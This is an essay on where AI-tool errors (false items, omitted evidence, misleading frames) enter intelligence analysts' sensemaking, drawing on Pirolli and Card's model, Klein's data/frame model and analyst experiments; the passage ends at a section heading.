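# Where AI errors hide in the analyst's sensemaking cycle

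## How analysts reach a judgment and where AI enters the work

Intelligence analysis turns information into judgments that a government, an army or a police force can act on. An analyst studies agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images, embassy cables and public sources, decides what they mean, and tells a client what is happening or what is likely to happen next. Researchers call the mental side of this work sensemaking, the deliberate effort to understand events by fitting data to a frame and adjusting the frame to fit the data. A frame is the story, map, script or plan that an analyst uses to explain the data and to decide what counts as data.

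Analysts now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to find, translate and summarise documents, suggest interpretations and draft text. The tools make mistakes in all of these tasks. Analysts notice some of the mistakes at once, but others reach the finished judgment because nobody thinks to question them.

### What analysts produce, and under what pressure

The National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), a description of the job in US agencies, mentions reports as small as a single slide or a corrected map coordinate, as well as cables to the field and formal articles for the President's Daily Brief, which goes to the president and a handful of senior officials. Other clients include Congress, military commanders and law enforcement. Most analysts have an "account", a standing area of responsibility that may be as broad as China's Communist Party or as narrow as one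 terrorist leader's habits. Much of their work supports decisions that the client must make soon. Strategic analysis looks further ahead and often begins where the directly relevant information ends, so the analyst has to rely on history, logic and theory. Its errors can also take longer to discover, since a wrong forecast about a regime may go undetected for years, while a mistake about a ship's current location will soon become apparent.

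*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes the pressures on analysts in more detail. It includes interviews that Susan Hutchins, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card held with ten military analysts at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, who had ten years' experience on average. Six had worked mainly on tactical questions and four on strategic ones. They spoke of looking for "little jewels in the huge data stream" while knowing that about 90% of the stream was irrelevant, and of constantly fearing they would miss something. One had six weeks to judge whether President Estrada of the Philippines would fall, whether there would be a coup, and how the outcome would affect the United States. He had no background in the region or in political science, so he started by reading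 travel books.

The National Academies found that analysts still struggled with a steadily growing amount of secret and public material, and that they often skipped some steps of their work when short of time.

Hutchins and colleagues also heard about habits, long predating language models, that can affect which information analysts doubt. Interviewees gave more weight to the types of data they understood, and they admitted that this could lead them to wrong conclusions. Several described a tendency to discount information they did not expect.

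### Pirolli and Card's model of the work

Pirolli and Card, both then at the Palo Alto Research Center, used this kind of interview to draw a model of how an analyst gets from raw material to a conclusion. Pirolli calls the model "notional". Its diagram shows the material as boxes and the processes that act on it as circles, arranged by how much effort the analyst has put in and how structured the material has become. The processes form two large loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what matters. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model that best fits the evidence.

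*Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) lists the boxes of the sensemaking cycle in order: external sources, shoebox, evidence file, schema, hypothesis, presentation. External sources are everything the analyst could read. The analyst searches and filters them, and puts the small part that looks worth closer attention into the shoebox. The analyst then reads those items and extracts only the passages and facts relevant to the case into the evidence file. The analyst of the Philippines spent the first week on general history and the second on embassy cables and material from intelligence centres. The cables were second-hand, so he had to corroborate them and decide which to trust. This work produced files on about 125 people, including insurgent leaders, politicians and figures with ties to crime.

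The sensemaking loop starts from those files. The analyst first builds schemas, which are arrangements of the evidence that make conclusions easier to draw. He sorted the same people into supporters and opponents of Estrada, then by military unit, family, home region, voting record and involvement in earlier coup attempts, to see where their loyalties might fall. He organised the material around five hypotheses, drew a diagram of relationships for each scenario and compared the hypotheses in tables. The presentation was the brief he had to deliver.

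Analysts move through these boxes in both directions, in what Pirolli describes as an opportunistic mix of bottom-up movement, from data to theory, and top-down movement, from theory to data. In the Philippine case, the analyst wrote down questions, such as whether the military would step in before a vote, and went back through all his material to answer them. According to the summary of the model in *Quoka Atlas of Scholarly Knowledge Production* (2021), building a new schema can also lead the analyst to re-evaluate the evidence or look for more.

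The top-down path is important for finding AI errors because it leads from a doubtful conclusion back to the source of the mistake. If the evidence file holds an AI summary instead of the original cable, an analyst who goes back to check can only compare the summary with itself. To get further, the analyst needs the item's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it.

The typical difficulty in the foraging loop, according to Pirolli, is that there are far more data than anyone can attend to in the time available. In the sensemaking loop, it is considering the full range of hypotheses and testing each one fairly against the data. AI tools are meant to help with both.

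The evidence for the model is modest. It comes from ten people recalling past assignments, and Hutchins and colleagues warned against generalising from any narrow set of tasks in so varied a field. Such interviews also cannot reveal errors that the analysts never noticed. Berret and Munzner raise a more basic objection, that in Pirolli and Card's sequence the schema appears only after the analyst has gathered evidence, whereas people bring unstated schemas to a problem before they look at any data. The National Academies similarly say that an analyst always works with some theory of the account, for instance that a country is stable or about to become volatile. That theory affects how the analyst sorts the daily flow of information and which questions seem worth asking.

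### Six stages of work

With that correction, the work falls into six stages. The first comes before anything in Pirolli and Card's diagram; the other five follow it.

| Work stage | What the analyst does | Place in Pirolli and Card's model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and first frame | Agrees or chooses the question, with some expectation of the answer | Before the first box |
| Searching and filtering | Picks out items worth reading | External sources to shoebox |
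| Extracting and summarising | Pulls out facts and passages, translates, condenses | Shoebox to evidence file |
| Fitting evidence to the frame | Arranges the evidence so that it supports an explanation | Evidence file to schema and hypothesis |
| Questioning and comparing frames | Tests rival explanations and goes back for missing or contrary evidence | Hypotheses, with top-down movement to all earlier boxes |
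| Writing up and handing on | Drafts, cites sources, consults colleagues, goes through editing, delivers | Hypothesis to presentation |

The stages overlap in practice. An analyst who decides how far to trust a cable while reading it is already judging how well the evidence fits the frame.

### What AI does at each stage

In a speech on 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency would add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms in the coming years, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would sort incoming material, flag trends, draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents. In 2025 the agency had more than 300 AI projects and used AI to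 generate an intelligence report for the first time.

News accounts differ on how much humans were involved in that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it was produced with no human involvement, and gives a two-year timeline for putting AI coworkers in every analytic platform. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico, also calls the report fully autonomous. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it, which leaves open whether anyone checked the result before it went out. Semafor also notes that an allied service, Britain's MI6, was already using AI in 2024.

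Searching and filtering is the most natural place for such tools, given the volume of material. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND study (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), distinguishes four roles for AI: automated analysis, support for collection, support for evaluation, and information prioritisation. A prioritisation system directs analysts to some items and lets them pass over the rest. The study models this role mathematically and finds that the system's value depends on how people use it as well as on its own properties. A filter that wrongly discards one item in twenty does less harm in an office that still samples the discards than in one that never opens them. Filtering errors predate AI. The National Academies observe that analysts often filter by title or subject heading, which goes wrong when the originator has described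 the content badly.

For extracting and summarising, the CIA's projects include data processing and language translation, according to The Decoder. Research prototypes go further. *VisPile* (2025) presents a system that combines large language models with maps of the links between people, places and events, and its design follows Pirolli and Card's loop. The system is meant for analysts to group related documents into piles, collect reportable snippets from each pile, and verify the snippets against the documents, which keeps them traceable to their source.

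Official interest in using AI to fit evidence to the frame is clearest in the military. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined how the US Department of the Air Force could use AI to fuse information from several kinds of intelligence to find, fix and track targets. Such fusion goes beyond collection, because joining a radar signal to an image is already a hypothesis that both belong to the same object.

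There is less evidence on the first and fifth stages, where people set and compare frames. The data analysts in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of generative AI in data work, thought it could help them generate hypotheses and find ways to test them. They were not intelligence analysts, and they were describing possibilities more than established practice. Ellis's trend-flagging tools also belong partly to the first stage, because a flagged trend easily becomes the analyst's next question.

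The CIA's plans for AI are most explicit about writing up. Ellis promised that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and in the same sentence listed drafting key judgments among its tasks. Drafting a key judgment is hard to separate from the thinking, because the judgment states which explanation the analyst has settled on and how firmly. Someone who edits a fluent draft starts from the draft's explanation.

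Some practitioners would divide the work differently. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by a team that builds AI-based intelligence programmes, assigns high-volume collection, tagging and presentation to the machine and reserves judgment for people because, it argues, a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. It also says that finished reports usually omit the alternatives the analyst considered and the doubts about sources, a weakness that predates AI. Even a reader inclined to question an AI error therefore has little information to do so. The team is arguing for its own product design and concedes that it has yet to show results over a long record.

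These statements describe where agencies and builders want to use AI. They give no error rates and do not show how often analysts check the tools' output.

### Three kinds of error

AI tools can mislead an analyst in three ways. Suppose an analyst must judge whether the army of a small republic will support its president through an election.

An evidence error is a false, distorted or outdated item that an AI tool supplies as data. For example, a tool might mistranslate a radio interview to say that a general refused to attend the president's parade, when he had said he was too ill to go. These errors arise mostly when tools extract or summarise information, though a drafting tool can also add one at the end of the process. In a real case, West Midlands Police in England included in its intelligence a football match that had never taken place.

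Left-out evidence is a relevant item that an AI search, filter or summary fails to show. For example, an AI summary of a week of provincial news may be true in every sentence but omit a two-line notice that a garrison near the capital has cancelled all leave.

A frame error is an interpretation, hypothesis or question from an AI tool that is wrong or too narrow. For example, an analyst asks for possible outcomes and the tool gives three versions of an army coup, but no outcome in which the president cancels the election with the army's help. Frame errors can enter when the analyst sets the question or asks for rival hypotheses, and through the wording of a draft.

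Whether an error survives depends partly on automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. An analyst who accepts a bad translation from a tool that is right 99% of the time may have been unlucky, but placing the same trust in a tool that is right 70% of the time is bias. Automation bias can also lead an analyst not to look for something because the system raised no flag and the analyst assumes nothing happened.

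Users' trust in their systems already varied in the interviews Pirolli published. Some grew comfortable with their own command's database in a way that could lead them to a wrong conclusion, while others distrusted systems whose results made no sense to them. Warren and colleagues advise analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so they can anticipate its failures. They also want the Air Force to guard against analysts losing their own skills. The advice about training data suits a purpose-built classifier better than a general commercial model, because analysts usually won't know what data the commercial model was trained on.

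### When an error is dangerous

An error is dangerous in proportion to its effect on the judgment and to its chance of passing unquestioned. As a rough formula:

danger = effect × chance of passing unquestioned

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mistranslated interview has an effect of 6 on a scale of 10 and goes unquestioned one time in three. Its danger is 6 × 1/3, or 2. The missing notice about the garrison has an effect of only 4 but goes unquestioned nine times in ten, so its danger is 4 × 9/10, or 3.6, which makes it the more dangerous error despite its smaller effect. Comparing whole tools would also require knowing how often each tool makes each kind of error.

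The second factor depends on who can question the material. The National Academies note that an analyst is rarely the only person to see an incoming report. Hundreds of others may have read it, and editors and colleagues review the analyst's own text before it goes out, often catching faults in reasoning as well as style. But this only protects material that several people see. An AI summary written for one analyst may have no other reader, and consulting colleagues is one of the steps that analysts skip when rushed. Some errors are also harder to notice than others. Someone can check a false item against its source, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. A poor frame is visible, but the analyst has to think of a better one to fault it.

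People may accept what they could easily have checked, so it does not follow that analysts catch false items and miss the rest. Pirolli and Card's model is of limited help in predicting whether analysts will check an item. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018) notes that the model explains little about the reasoning by which analysts form hypotheses. The model explains just as little about what makes them abandon one, a question central to the data/frame model of the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues.

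## The data/frame model and what it predicts about unquestioned AI input

Klein works in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure and uncertainty. He and his colleagues drew the data/frame model from incidents described by fire commanders, nurses monitoring premature babies, naval officers identifying aircraft, and drivers who had lost their way. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Institute, describes three years of work on the model and three experiments that tested parts of it.

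In the data/frame model, unlike Pirolli and Card's, people have a frame from the start, however rough, and use it to pick out data. They begin to doubt the frame when something does not fit. An AI error that fits the frame gives them no such reason for doubt, and most of the model's predictions about AI input follow from this.

### The six activities

*Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) illustrates the model with Joe, a trainee pilot who flew a small Cessna alone across Ohio. His frame was his flight plan, a route south with towns and runways marked along it. The directional gyroscope, which showed his heading, was off by about 20 degrees, so Joe drifted east while his instruments showed him on course.

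Elaborating a frame means adding to it by looking for more data, drawing inferences and filling gaps. Joe elaborated his frame whenever he matched a town on the ground to a town on the map. Questioning a frame means noticing that some data do not fit it. The first runway Joe passed was 20 or 30 degrees off the direction on his map, which did not bother him. About half an hour into the flight, another runway was more than 45 degrees off, and he began to wonder whether he was lost.

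Preserving a frame means keeping it despite contrary data. This can be the right choice, because data are sometimes wrong. But people also preserve frames with knowledge shields, which are arguments that explain away contrary data. When the first town looked too large, Joe supposed that it had grown since the map was made. Later, when he was seriously in doubt, he checked his frame against his instruments, which were the source of the error. They seemed to be working and showed him on course, so he flew on.

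Joe never compared frames, but neonatal nurses often do. A nurse may collect signs that a baby is healthy while building a rival account in which the baby has an infection, then judge which account explains the signs better. Seeking a frame means deliberately searching for data to build a new one. Joe did this at the Ohio River, where he could not explain away the bends and the factory smokestacks. When people reframe, they switch to the new frame by choosing new starting points, reinterpreting old data and recovering what they had discarded. From the river, Joe worked out that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east and planned a new route.

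A piece of local knowledge had helped him. Farmers have cleared the flat land in Ohio, so the woods below him suggested hills, and the map showed higher ground to the east. Klein's group calls such pieces of knowledge fragmentary mental models. They think experts reason much as novices do but have more of these fragments, and so have more definite expectations that events can violate.

Joe could also see the ground without the gyroscope. An analyst who gets both a summary and the check on that summary from one AI tool has no similarly independent reference.

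### Anchors, triggers and recognition

People build a frame from a few anchors, the data elements that first suggest an explanation. Sieck and colleagues put the usual number at one or two and the maximum at three or four. *How Experts Sensemake*, a Commoncog article for business readers, retells an example from Klein's research. Captain B., an army staff officer, wanted to know why two helicopters had collided during a night exercise. At first he knew only that it had been dark, and he suspected that night-vision goggles had caused one aircraft to drift. When he heard about bad weather, he blamed cloud. He then learned that the helicopters had been flying below the clouds and that one of them carried a load in a sling, which makes an aircraft hard to slow down. That became his new anchor, but he could not see why the least agile helicopter had been at the back. It was there because the wind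 had shifted, forcing the formation into a new approach with a U-turn that nobody had rehearsed.

Captain B. recovered because new facts kept arriving and he kept noticing what his story left out. According to Commoncog, the earlier a flawed anchor enters, the harder it is to recover from, and people struggle to reuse a fact that anchors one frame as an anchor for another. In *Investigative sense making in criminal contexts*, Ormerod, Barrett and Taylor report similar preliminary results from detectives: striking early cues brought to mind legally defined scripts, which then guided how the detectives interpreted the data. If an analyst starts a new problem by reading an AI summary, the anchors will probably come from that summary.

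Sieck and colleagues list three triggers for questioning a frame: data that are inconsistent with it, anomalies (departures from what is normal in such a situation), and violated expectancies, where something happens other than what the frame led someone to expect. In each case, people must notice a clash between what they observe and what they already believe.

Experienced people often do not get as far as deliberate sensemaking. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes what they do when a situation looks familiar. As Commoncog summarises it, they know which cues to watch, what to expect, which goals are plausible and what to do, and they quickly imagine the action to check that it would work. Commoncog links this to the data/frame model by suggesting that people turn to sensemaking when they do not recognise the situation or an expectation fails, though it notes that Klein has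 never stated this link explicitly. If the link holds, an analyst might accept an AI summary in the familiar format of a daily report on recognition alone.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, 11 US Army specialists in information operations (the military work of influencing how people see events) read situation reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia. Their commanding officer had designated five as experts. Each scenario mixed three story lines with unrelated messages. In one story line, officials were preparing camps for refugees over the winter while a sewage problem grew in one of the camps. The participants thought aloud and stopped at intervals to describe what they believed was happening. Coders split these descriptions into single statements and sorted them.

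Elaborating made up 61% of the novices' sensemaking statements and 64% of the experts'. Questioning made up 37% of the novices' statements and 32% of the experts', and comparing frames made up 2% and 5%. The two groups did not differ significantly.

The questioning figures probably overstate how much doubt there was. The coders had a category for anomalies, meaning statements that one fact or interpretation contradicted another, but no statements fell into it. They counted requests for information, admissions of not understanding, and remarks that an understanding had changed as questioning. Someone who asks for more information may only want to fill a gap in a story they already accept. The coding could also separate only three of the six activities. An earlier analysis of the same research sessions had found that experts were more likely to question the quality of the data, while novices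 tended to take the data at face value. That difference did not appear with the later categories.

In the second experiment, 60 people read about a provincial governor in a real case from Afghanistan. They were 20 civilians without military experience, 23 soldiers near the end of their information operations training, and 17 people with field experience, four of whom their peers had nominated as experts. The favourable information was that the governor supported the new government, had no record of building militias or trafficking drugs, and had no known ties to US adversaries in the past ten years. The unfavourable information was that he had met US adversaries more than once, had left town for two or three weeks, and had answered evasively when an officer asked about his contacts.

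Participants questioned the favourable evidence 25% of the time, whatever their experience. They questioned the unfavourable evidence much more often, and the rate rose with experience.

| Response to the governor scenario | Civilians | Trained novices | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned unfavourable evidence | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Said judgment should wait for more data | 30% | 57% | 59% |
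| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Average number of hypotheses | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Considered that he was being pragmatic | 5% | 0% | 12% |

The last row matters most for accuracy. In the real case, the governor was building relationships with every faction in his area. Only about three of the 60 participants considered such an explanation, while 47% considered that he was anti-American. Most of the Americans on the spot also took him for an enemy at first, and the officer responsible needed about two months and a meeting with the governor to settle on the right answer.

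The gap between 25% and 77% could mean that people let agreeable data pass, but it could also reflect differences in the items' content. The briefing began by describing the governor as a supporter of the government, so the favourable items fitted the first available frame. Most of them were also background facts, several about things he had not done. The unfavourable items were recent incidents that hinted at danger, and almost anyone would question an evasive answer. Sieck and colleagues did not present the same item as support in one version and as a contradiction in another, so the experiment cannot show whether people responded to an item's content or to whether it fitted the frame.

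The third experiment gave the same people a case from Kosovo, where US forces were reducing the armed escort for a bus that took Serb students to college. As they did, daily ridership fell from 60–80 to 50–60, and then to 10. Most participants (73%) saw that drop as the central problem. Far fewer asked why the students had stopped riding: 10% of civilians, 4% of novices, 23% of those with field experience, and two of the four experts. Similar numbers asked whether someone else was making the decision for the students.

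The students' mothers had stopped them from taking the bus. Only three participants mentioned the family, and experience made no difference. The Americans in Kosovo had also taken a long time to find this out, because they assumed that college students decide for themselves. Their cultural adviser, a Serb by birth, had missed it too.

Noticing that something is wrong is therefore only part of questioning a frame. Most of these participants noticed the anomaly but did not question the assumption behind it. Sieck and colleagues based this experiment on research by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, in which people tried to discover how genes control one another. Those who kept looking for support for their first hypothesis after getting contrary results never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the contrary results tended to find it. In the bus scenario, participants also became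 slightly more confident after talking the case through, although they had no new information.

These experiments are mainly relevant to two stages of the work, fitting evidence to the frame and questioning or comparing frames. The experimenters chose and wrote all the material, so the participants had nothing to search, filter or summarise. There were only four nominated experts, and some participants said the field was too new to have any experts. The findings show how people handled reports from human sources, with no AI involved, and people may well treat a machine's output differently.

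### Where an AI error enters

*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) puts the model into mathematical form, which helps locate each kind of AI error. It calls data "evidence" and frames "hypotheses". An extraction function *f* turns the available raw information, *I*, into a set of evidence, *E* = *f*(*I*). A retrieval function *r* uses that evidence to select the hypotheses worth considering, *H* = *r*(*E*). A scoring function *s* then rates each hypothesis from 0 to 1 on how well it explains the evidence.

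The decision maker compares the best score with an acceptance threshold, δ. If the score is below δ, they keep searching for more evidence, more hypotheses, or both. They stop once a hypothesis reaches δ.

An evidence error is a false item that the extraction function puts in *E*. Evidence can also be left out, either because the extraction function misses an item in *I* or because a search tool never brought the item into *I*. The formulas do not cover the second case, because they take the available information as given. A frame error comes from the retrieval function when the right hypothesis is missing from *H*, and from the scoring function when a weak hypothesis gets too high a score. Choosing a bad question is an error that occurs before any of the three functions is applied.

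One error can lead to another. Retrieval depends on the evidence, so a false item can bring in a false hypothesis, and a missing item can keep out the right one. A wrong hypothesis can also reach the threshold when the right one is absent, because each score measures how well that hypothesis explains the evidence at hand. A false item that supports the leading hypothesis raises its score, so the search ends sooner and the analyst has less chance of finding the mistake.

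In the basic equations the evidence set only grows, so a false item stays in it. Zheng and colleagues deal with this in their prototype for diagnosing skin cancer by letting doctors correct the features that the AI reports in an image, add or remove diagnoses, and change which evidence counts for or against each one. The screen shows unconfirmed AI evidence in a different colour. The team had not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists. The equations organise the problem but don't estimate how often people accept bad evidence.

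### Predictions for the six work stages

Sieck and colleagues briefly considered tools that condense large amounts of data for intelligence analysts. They thought such tools could change the data an analyst works with but could not transmit a frame directly, because people always use their own frames to interpret what they see. This distinction is harder to maintain with language models, because they write explanations in ordinary prose that an analyst can adopt as a starting point within seconds.

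The predictions below are inferences from the model. None of the experiments described above tested them.

| Work stage | Main AI error | Inferred prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and first frame | Frame error | Analysts rarely question it, because they have few data or expectations to set against it |
| Searching and filtering | Left-out evidence | Analysts do not notice the gap unless they expected that particular item |
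| Extracting and summarising | Evidence error | Analysts question false items that contradict the frame and accept those that fit |
| Fitting evidence to the frame | Repeated or wrongly linked items | Analysts take them as further support |
| Questioning and comparing frames | Frame error | Analysts look for faults, but mostly among the explanations the tool has offered |
| Writing up and handing on | Overstated or unsupported text | Authors accept wording that agrees with their conclusion; readers see too little of the evidence to object |

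A supplied first frame affects the analysis well after the first stage, because it determines what later looks anomalous. Take the analyst from the earlier example, who must judge whether the army of a small republic will support its president through an election. Suppose an AI background note presents the main danger as a coup by junior officers. When a loyal general cancels all leave at the garrison near the capital, the news looks reassuring, since the general seems to be guarding against the coup. If the note had also mentioned that the president and the army might cancel the election together, the same news would look alarming.

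Evidence left out of a summary can violate an analyst's expectations only by its absence, and only if the analyst knew to expect it. Someone who has read the republic's provincial newspapers every week for years may wonder why a summary has no garrison news, but a newcomer to the account will not. Experience should therefore protect against some omissions, though mainly in routine material, where people know what ought to be there.

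Evidence errors should be easiest to catch when they contradict the frame, so the errors that survive will tend to support what the analyst already thinks. The rates from the governor scenario can illustrate the size of the effect, although they were not meant for this purpose. Imagine that a tool with no bias of its own produces 100 false items that support an analyst's view and 100 that contradict it. If the analyst questions 25% of the supporting items and 77% of the contradicting ones, 75 supporting items and 23 contradicting ones go unquestioned. About three quarters of the surviving errors then support the analyst's view.

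The model describes spontaneous doubt, which limits these predictions. An analyst may check a citation because office rules require it, or because the tool has been wrong before, whether or not the item fits the frame. The model also gives no rates, so it does not show whether a bad first frame or a missing document is more likely to go unnoticed.

### Repetition and omission in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much an unquestioned input can matter. The analyst starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the army will support the president. An agent then reports that a senior general has ordered his officers to stay loyal. The analyst thinks this report is four times as likely if the army will support the president as if it will not. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

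Now suppose the analyst reads three AI summaries instead of the report: a daily digest, a profile of the general and a note on army morale. All three rely on the same agent, but none names the source. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by four three times and reaches 64 to 1, or about 98%. The correct figure is still 80%, because the second and third summaries add no new evidence. The summaries can cause this error even if every sentence in them is true, because they omit their provenance.

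Suppose also that the tool left out the notice about cancelled leave, and that this notice is eight times as likely if the army is about to desert the president. Its likelihood ratio is 1/8. Combined with the single report, the notice would have brought the odds to 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, and lowered the probability from 80% to 33%, reversing the analyst's judgment.

The two errors make each other worse. If the analyst finds the notice after counting the report three times, the odds fall from 64 to 1 to only 8 to 1, which is still a probability of 89%. The analyst may also never find the notice, because someone with an acceptance threshold of 90% would keep looking at 80% but would already have stopped at 98%.

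*Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)* (Burns, 2014), a technical report for a US intelligence research programme, applies similar arithmetic to a real case from Klein's research. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an analyst, Major A. S., saw a sudden rise in reports of small planes flying low over nuclear plants. It looked like terrorist surveillance. Burns supposes that the major was 80% sure al-Qaeda was active there before he considered the reports, and 88% sure afterwards. The major then read an al-Qaeda manual that told members to avoid attention. To represent this, Burns cuts the chance that al-Qaeda would cause such flights from 90% to 1%, which lowers the probability of al-Qaeda surveillance to 7%.

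The major was a pilot and knew that instructors taught students to look for nuclear plants when they got lost. He mapped the routes between nearby airports, found that they crossed the restricted zones, and learned that none of the detained pilots appeared to be a threat. By the end, Burns puts the student explanation at 90%. Burns chose the numbers to match the story, and the major never gave any. Still, they show how much depended on one instruction in one document. An AI summary of the manual that omitted this instruction would have left the estimate at 88%.

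### Can the model be wrong?

Burns turned to probabilities because the original model was too loosely specified to measure. A frame can be almost any explanatory structure, and it is unclear whether the "elements" it connects are data, frames or both. The model also omits likelihoods, the probabilities of seeing the evidence if each explanation were true. This vagueness suggests that the model is unfalsifiable, though Burns does not say so. We can say that an analyst who keeps an opinion preserved his frame and that one who changes it reframed, so the model fits either outcome.

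Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, had already defended the model against the related charge that it is only common sense. They argue that it yields testable hypotheses that are not obvious, and that it departs from common beliefs in five areas, including commitment to hypotheses and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes). In their account, people need a frame to guide any search, so a search that mostly returns supporting evidence is not necessarily at fault. Whether such a search is called confirmation bias makes little difference to catching AI errors, because a false item that agrees with the analyst gets less scrutiny either way.

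Commoncog offers a more specific test of the claim by Klein's group that experts commit to a frame early and then watch for violations. One expert who succeeded in real work by keeping an open mind would count against that claim. But Commoncog also advises checking whether such a person is really a top performer, which makes a counterexample easy to dismiss. The evidence from Sieck and colleagues is mixed. In the first experiment, experts hedged less than novices, which fits early commitment, but in the governor scenario, people with field experience were about twice as likely as civilians to say that judgment should wait. That result is weak because the two coders initially agreed only 56% of the time on whether a participant had said this.

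In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber accept the model's main idea but object that its concept of a "frame" mixes general knowledge with beliefs about a particular case, and too easily suggests one frame in one person's head. They studied a military exercise in which a team intercepted radio messages from a simulated enemy landing. The analyst identified units using printed tables that linked types of radio to levels of command, and the team's conclusions determined what the radio operators listened for next. In a team like this, an AI error in a reference table could distort the reading of many messages, whereas an error in one message might affect only one unit on the map. A frame error could also return to the search stage as an instruction about what to collect, and the people who received the instruction might never learn where it came from.

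Later researchers have tested the questioning step on its own. In *Easy Does It*, Lehman and Veinott (2022) asked people to explain ambiguous social situations and measured questioning by how likely they thought an unexpected outcome was. This measure correlated most strongly with how easily people came up with explanations. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that people doubt a frame more readily when they can easily think of another. In *The Question of Questioning*, Lehman (2024) followed this with seven studies of whether people question their frames unprompted and whether thinking about how events might have gone differently helps them question those frames.

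Researchers could test the prediction about AI input that fits the frame just as directly. They could plant false items in AI summaries, present each item to some analysts as support for their explanation and to others as a contradiction, and count how often each group challenges it. If both groups challenged the items equally often, the prediction would be wrong.

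## Simulation studies of fixation and of analysts under data overload

Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) came close to such a test in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, although they didn't plant the errors. They watched professional analysts investigate a rocket failure using press and trade reports, many of them wrong or out of date. Unlike the participants in Sieck's experiments, these analysts had to find their own material. The analysts had no AI tools, so their mistakes came from other people's writing and their own assumptions.

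### The rocket and the reports about it

The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, a slower rocket, and the value for horizontal speed grew too large for the software to store. The main and backup guidance units both shut down and sent diagnostic data to the flight computer. The computer treated these data as steering information and ordered an abrupt turn, which broke the rocket apart. The official inquiry published this explanation six weeks later.

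Launch failures usually have mechanical causes, so an experienced person would not have expected the cause of this one. Patterson and colleagues collected about 2,000 documents on it. About 60% dealt directly with the failure, 35% gave background, and 5% were irrelevant, such as articles about women named Ariane. The researchers chose nine as the best: the inquiry's report and eight detailed accounts that followed it.

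The ten analysts came from the same agency, one from each major division, and their managers considered them among the best. They had 7 to 30 years' experience. Some knew a little about the failure, but none felt able to give a briefing without research. Their task was to brief a client on when and why the failure happened and what its immediate effects were. They had three to four hours and could use a keyword search, a list of titles and dates, and a text editor. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their queries and the documents they opened.

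The results cover eight of the ten analysts. One of the others could not finish because the printer failed and he always worked from paper. The other investigated the loss of a different satellite, an error at the first of the six work stages, setting the question. Excluding him removed the most basic error in the study from its findings.

### Searching by narrowing

Every analyst began with a keyword query and added restrictions until the list looked short enough to browse. The final lists held 22 to 419 documents. The analysts opened 4 to 29 of these and based their briefings on one to four. Nobody widened a search. Some said they should run another query but did not, apparently reluctant to leave a list they had sorted, marked and come to know.

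All eight analysts missed some of the nine best documents without realising it. Their queries explain only some of the misses, because six of the eight final lists contained at least six of the nine, but nobody opened more than six. Analyst 8's list contained eight of them, and he opened none. The analysts chose which documents to open by title and date, which revealed little about quality. For example, "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a one-paragraph abstract, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the nine.

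Four analysts relied on at least one of the best documents for their briefing, and four relied on none. Coders then checked each spoken briefing against 20 facts about the failure.

| | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4 | 4 |
| Average experience | 10.5 years | 11 years |
| Average time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Average documents opened | 22 | 7 |
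| Accurate statements, total | 36 | 30 |
| Inaccurate statements, total | 0 | 6 |

Patterson and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in search skill, experience or prior knowledge, and they attribute the result to persistence. They call the patterns only suggestive because each group had four people and they ran several statistical tests on the same data. Analyst 8 is an exception because he spent 27 minutes and opened none of the best documents, yet made no statement that the coders marked as inaccurate.

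The wording of the question may also have contributed. It began "In 1996", and three analysts typed the year into their queries, which favoured documents from that year over later ones containing corrections. Only 14%, 24% and 27% of the documents on their lists were from after 1996, compared with 33% to 44% for the four other analysts whose lists the researchers checked. Those three analysts made all six inaccurate statements. They also opened the fewest documents, so we can't tell from the study whether the wording or the limited reading caused the errors. Still, it shows how one harmless word in a question can bias a search against the evidence that would correct the answer. An analyst who puts the same question to an AI search tool could introduce the same bias, and would be less likely to notice it if the tool returned a summary without dates.

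People are poor judges of what a search has missed. Patterson and colleagues cite research by Blair and Maron on legal searchers, who believed they had found about 75% of the relevant documents in a database but had actually found about 20%.

### Where the inaccurate statements came from

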